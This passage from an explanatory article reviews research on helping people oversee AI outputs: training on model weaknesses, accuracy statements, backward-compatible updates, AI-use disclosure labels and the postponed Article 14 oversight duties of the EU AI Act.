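| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
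| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 73.7% |

For traffic lights, people who had the lessons were 5.4 percentage points more accurate than people who had the AI but no lessons, the only statistically significant improvement between these groups. They also used the AI's answer more often, in 26% of cases rather than 17%, so the lessons did not work by making them suspicious of the AI.

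It is less clear that the content of the lessons was responsible. Another group, which received feedback but no descriptions, practised on examples from regions found by a different method and scored 80.4%. With groups of this size, the difference between 80.4% and 82.6% is too small to show that one kind of training worked better than the other.

The lessons did not help participants with the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that this was because GPT-3.5 was too much better than the participants at these questions, and because its explanations often already expressed uncertainty. The recommendations seem to have made participants less accurate on these questions, although the five-point fall was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

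Participants took the test with the same AI and on the same kinds of examples that the software had used to find the regions. The result therefore doesn't show that people could recognise a weakness the lessons hadn't covered. The method also needs examples with known answers, which are easier to get for traffic lights than for business advice.

### Stating how accurate a model is

Telling people a model's accuracy is much cheaper than training them, but in 2020 *Misplaced Trust* found no conclusive evidence on whether such information is useful, or to whom. People do respond to it, however. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran large randomised experiments with laypeople, measuring how much they said they trusted a model and how often they changed their own predictions to match the model's. Trust depended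 on both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed, and the effect of the stated accuracy could change with what they observed.

Revising a stated accuracy figure in the light of experience, though sensible, can make a reviewer's estimate less accurate when the model is uneven. Suppose a reviewer reads that a model is 90% accurate and gives that figure as much weight as 50 outputs of their own. They then see 50 outputs from tasks on which the model is 99% reliable, and their estimate rises to about 95%. If the model is only 54% reliable on the next type of task, the stated figure was 36 points too high, and the reviewer's new estimate is about 41 points too high.

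### Describing specific weaknesses

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people short, simple descriptions of how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. The descriptions covered only behaviour that was common or had serious consequences, and were meant to help people decide whether to rely on the AI and how to override it if it was wrong. They could help people spot the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was more accurate. But Mozannar and colleagues note that the study used simulated AIs, whose weaknesses the researchers could know exactly.

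With a real model, even accurate figures may be hard to use. In the traffic light experiment, everyone saw a card with the average accuracy of the AI (78%) and of people (72%), along with the AI's accuracy on images with no traffic lights (86%), one to four (62%), and more than five (90%). People who saw only this card did no better with the AI than without it.

People see only what the AI reports, so they can't tell which of these three figures applies without already knowing whether the image contains a traffic light, which is what they are trying to find out. If half of the images have no lights, 40% have a few and 10% have many, the same figures imply that the AI is right about 83% of the time when it reports a light and 73% of the time when it reports none. People given these two percentages would know to check reports of no light first.

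The benchmark scores in system cards, the documents that AI developers publish with new models, can have the same limitation. A reviewer can't tell from a 90% score on a coding benchmark whether to worry more about date formats or database queries. The reviewer's product may also use a different harness from the one in the test, and changing the harness changed scores on ARC-AGI-3 by tens of points. To make a card useful for oversight, developers would have to report error rates for kinds of work that a reviewer can recognise before knowing the answer, and describe what the errors look like.

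### When an update makes the lessons wrong

Even a perfect description of a model's weaknesses can become outdated when the developer changes the model. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues had people work with an AI for 150 rounds and, halfway through, replaced the 80% accurate version with one that was 85% accurate. Teams did better if the new version kept the error pattern people had learned, and worse if it introduced new errors. Performance eventually stabilized as people learned the new pattern.

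The rise in accuracy alone gives little idea of how much people have to relearn. In every 100 tasks, an update that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% might fix five of the 20 old failures and add no new ones, or fix all 20 and fail on 15 tasks the system used to get right.

Developers can train an update to make fewer new errors. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes a method that adds a penalty for each mistake the old version didn't make. Suppose one candidate update makes 15 errors in 100 tasks, 10 of them new, and another makes 18, 2 of them new. If each error counts as 1 and each new one adds a penalty of λ, the totals are 15 + 10λ and 18 + 2λ. The less accurate update has the lower total when λ is above 0.375. The right λ depends on how well users know the old version, since new errors do no special harm to users who never learned the old ones.

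A company that buys access to a model has no say in how the developer trains it, but it can keep a set of its own tasks with known answers and rerun them after every update. If the new version fails on 10% of one type of task, rerunning 30 saved tasks of that type has a 96% chance of revealing at least one failure. For tasks without a clear right answer, someone would have to grade the outputs again after each update.

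Failure training also goes out of date when the model is updated, because a reviewer who has practised on the old version's mistakes may look for the wrong ones. The habit of checking thoroughly might last through an update, since it is useful whatever errors the model makes. The simulator studies and the traffic light experiment can't confirm this, because none of them replaced the aid after training.

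### Labels that say AI was used

A manager may see only the work that an employee has labelled as AI-assisted, and never the model itself. Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker examined how supervisors react to such work in six studies for *The Leadership Quarterly*. Blizovsky (2026) reports on the Israeli science site Hayadan that five were economic games in which participants' decisions to trust someone affected their own earnings. In the sixth, academic supervisors assessed real work by their graduate students. The first two studies had 392 and 601 participants.

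*Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a result in which supervisors trusted an employee's report 68% of the time if the employee had worked without AI and 24% if the employee had used it. The supervisors did not base this decision on the quality of the report.

A label that reduces trust in all AI-assisted work doesn't help anyone find the errors in it. Suppose 90 of 100 AI-assisted reports are sound and the supervisor can't tell which. If trust falls from 68% to 24%, the supervisor accepts on average 4.4 fewer unsound reports, but also 39.6 fewer sound ones. Much less sound work is wasted if the supervisor checks the reports they distrust instead of rejecting them. A label might also offset the appeal of polished writing, which misled graders in the consultants' trial.

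*The transparency dilemma* reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than those who did not, and attributes the loss to doubts about whether using it was legitimate. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) gives the same explanation. People therefore seem to be reacting to more than the possibility of errors, though some loss of trust would be reasonable if AI-assisted reports contained more of them. A supervisor who thinks using AI is improper may distrust a routine summary as much as a risky legal argument, although the model is probably far more reliable on the summary.

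The employer's policy may affect the trust penalty. According to Blizovsky, the penalty remained when the employer permitted AI but was no longer statistically significant when the employer explicitly encouraged it. Tangermann writes that employees lost trust even where employers encouraged AI. Both could be right if encouragement left a smaller penalty that the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance.

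Employees who expect to lose trust if they disclose their use of AI also have a reason to hide it, which makes a missing label less informative. If 60 of 100 reports involve AI and employees label only half of those, 30 of the 70 unlabelled reports also involve AI. A supervisor who checks unlabelled reports less carefully, assuming they involve no AI, would be mistaken about more than two in five of them.

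Employees would probably help supervisors more by saying what they had checked. For example, an employee could report that AI wrote the first draft, and that they looked up every citation but did not recalculate the figures. The supervisor would then know to start by checking the figures.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls "automation bias".

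Making overseers aware that a system can fail is a modest goal. All the students in the spacecraft experiment knew that the aid could fail, yet most of those who had only been warned overlooked its first miss. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a developer who wanted to show that oversight works would have to go further, for example by planting errors and measuring what share of them overseers catch.

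The requirement does not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the duties that the Commission proposed to postpone, and the amending law came into force in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the date for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports a 12-month delay, to August 2028, for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.
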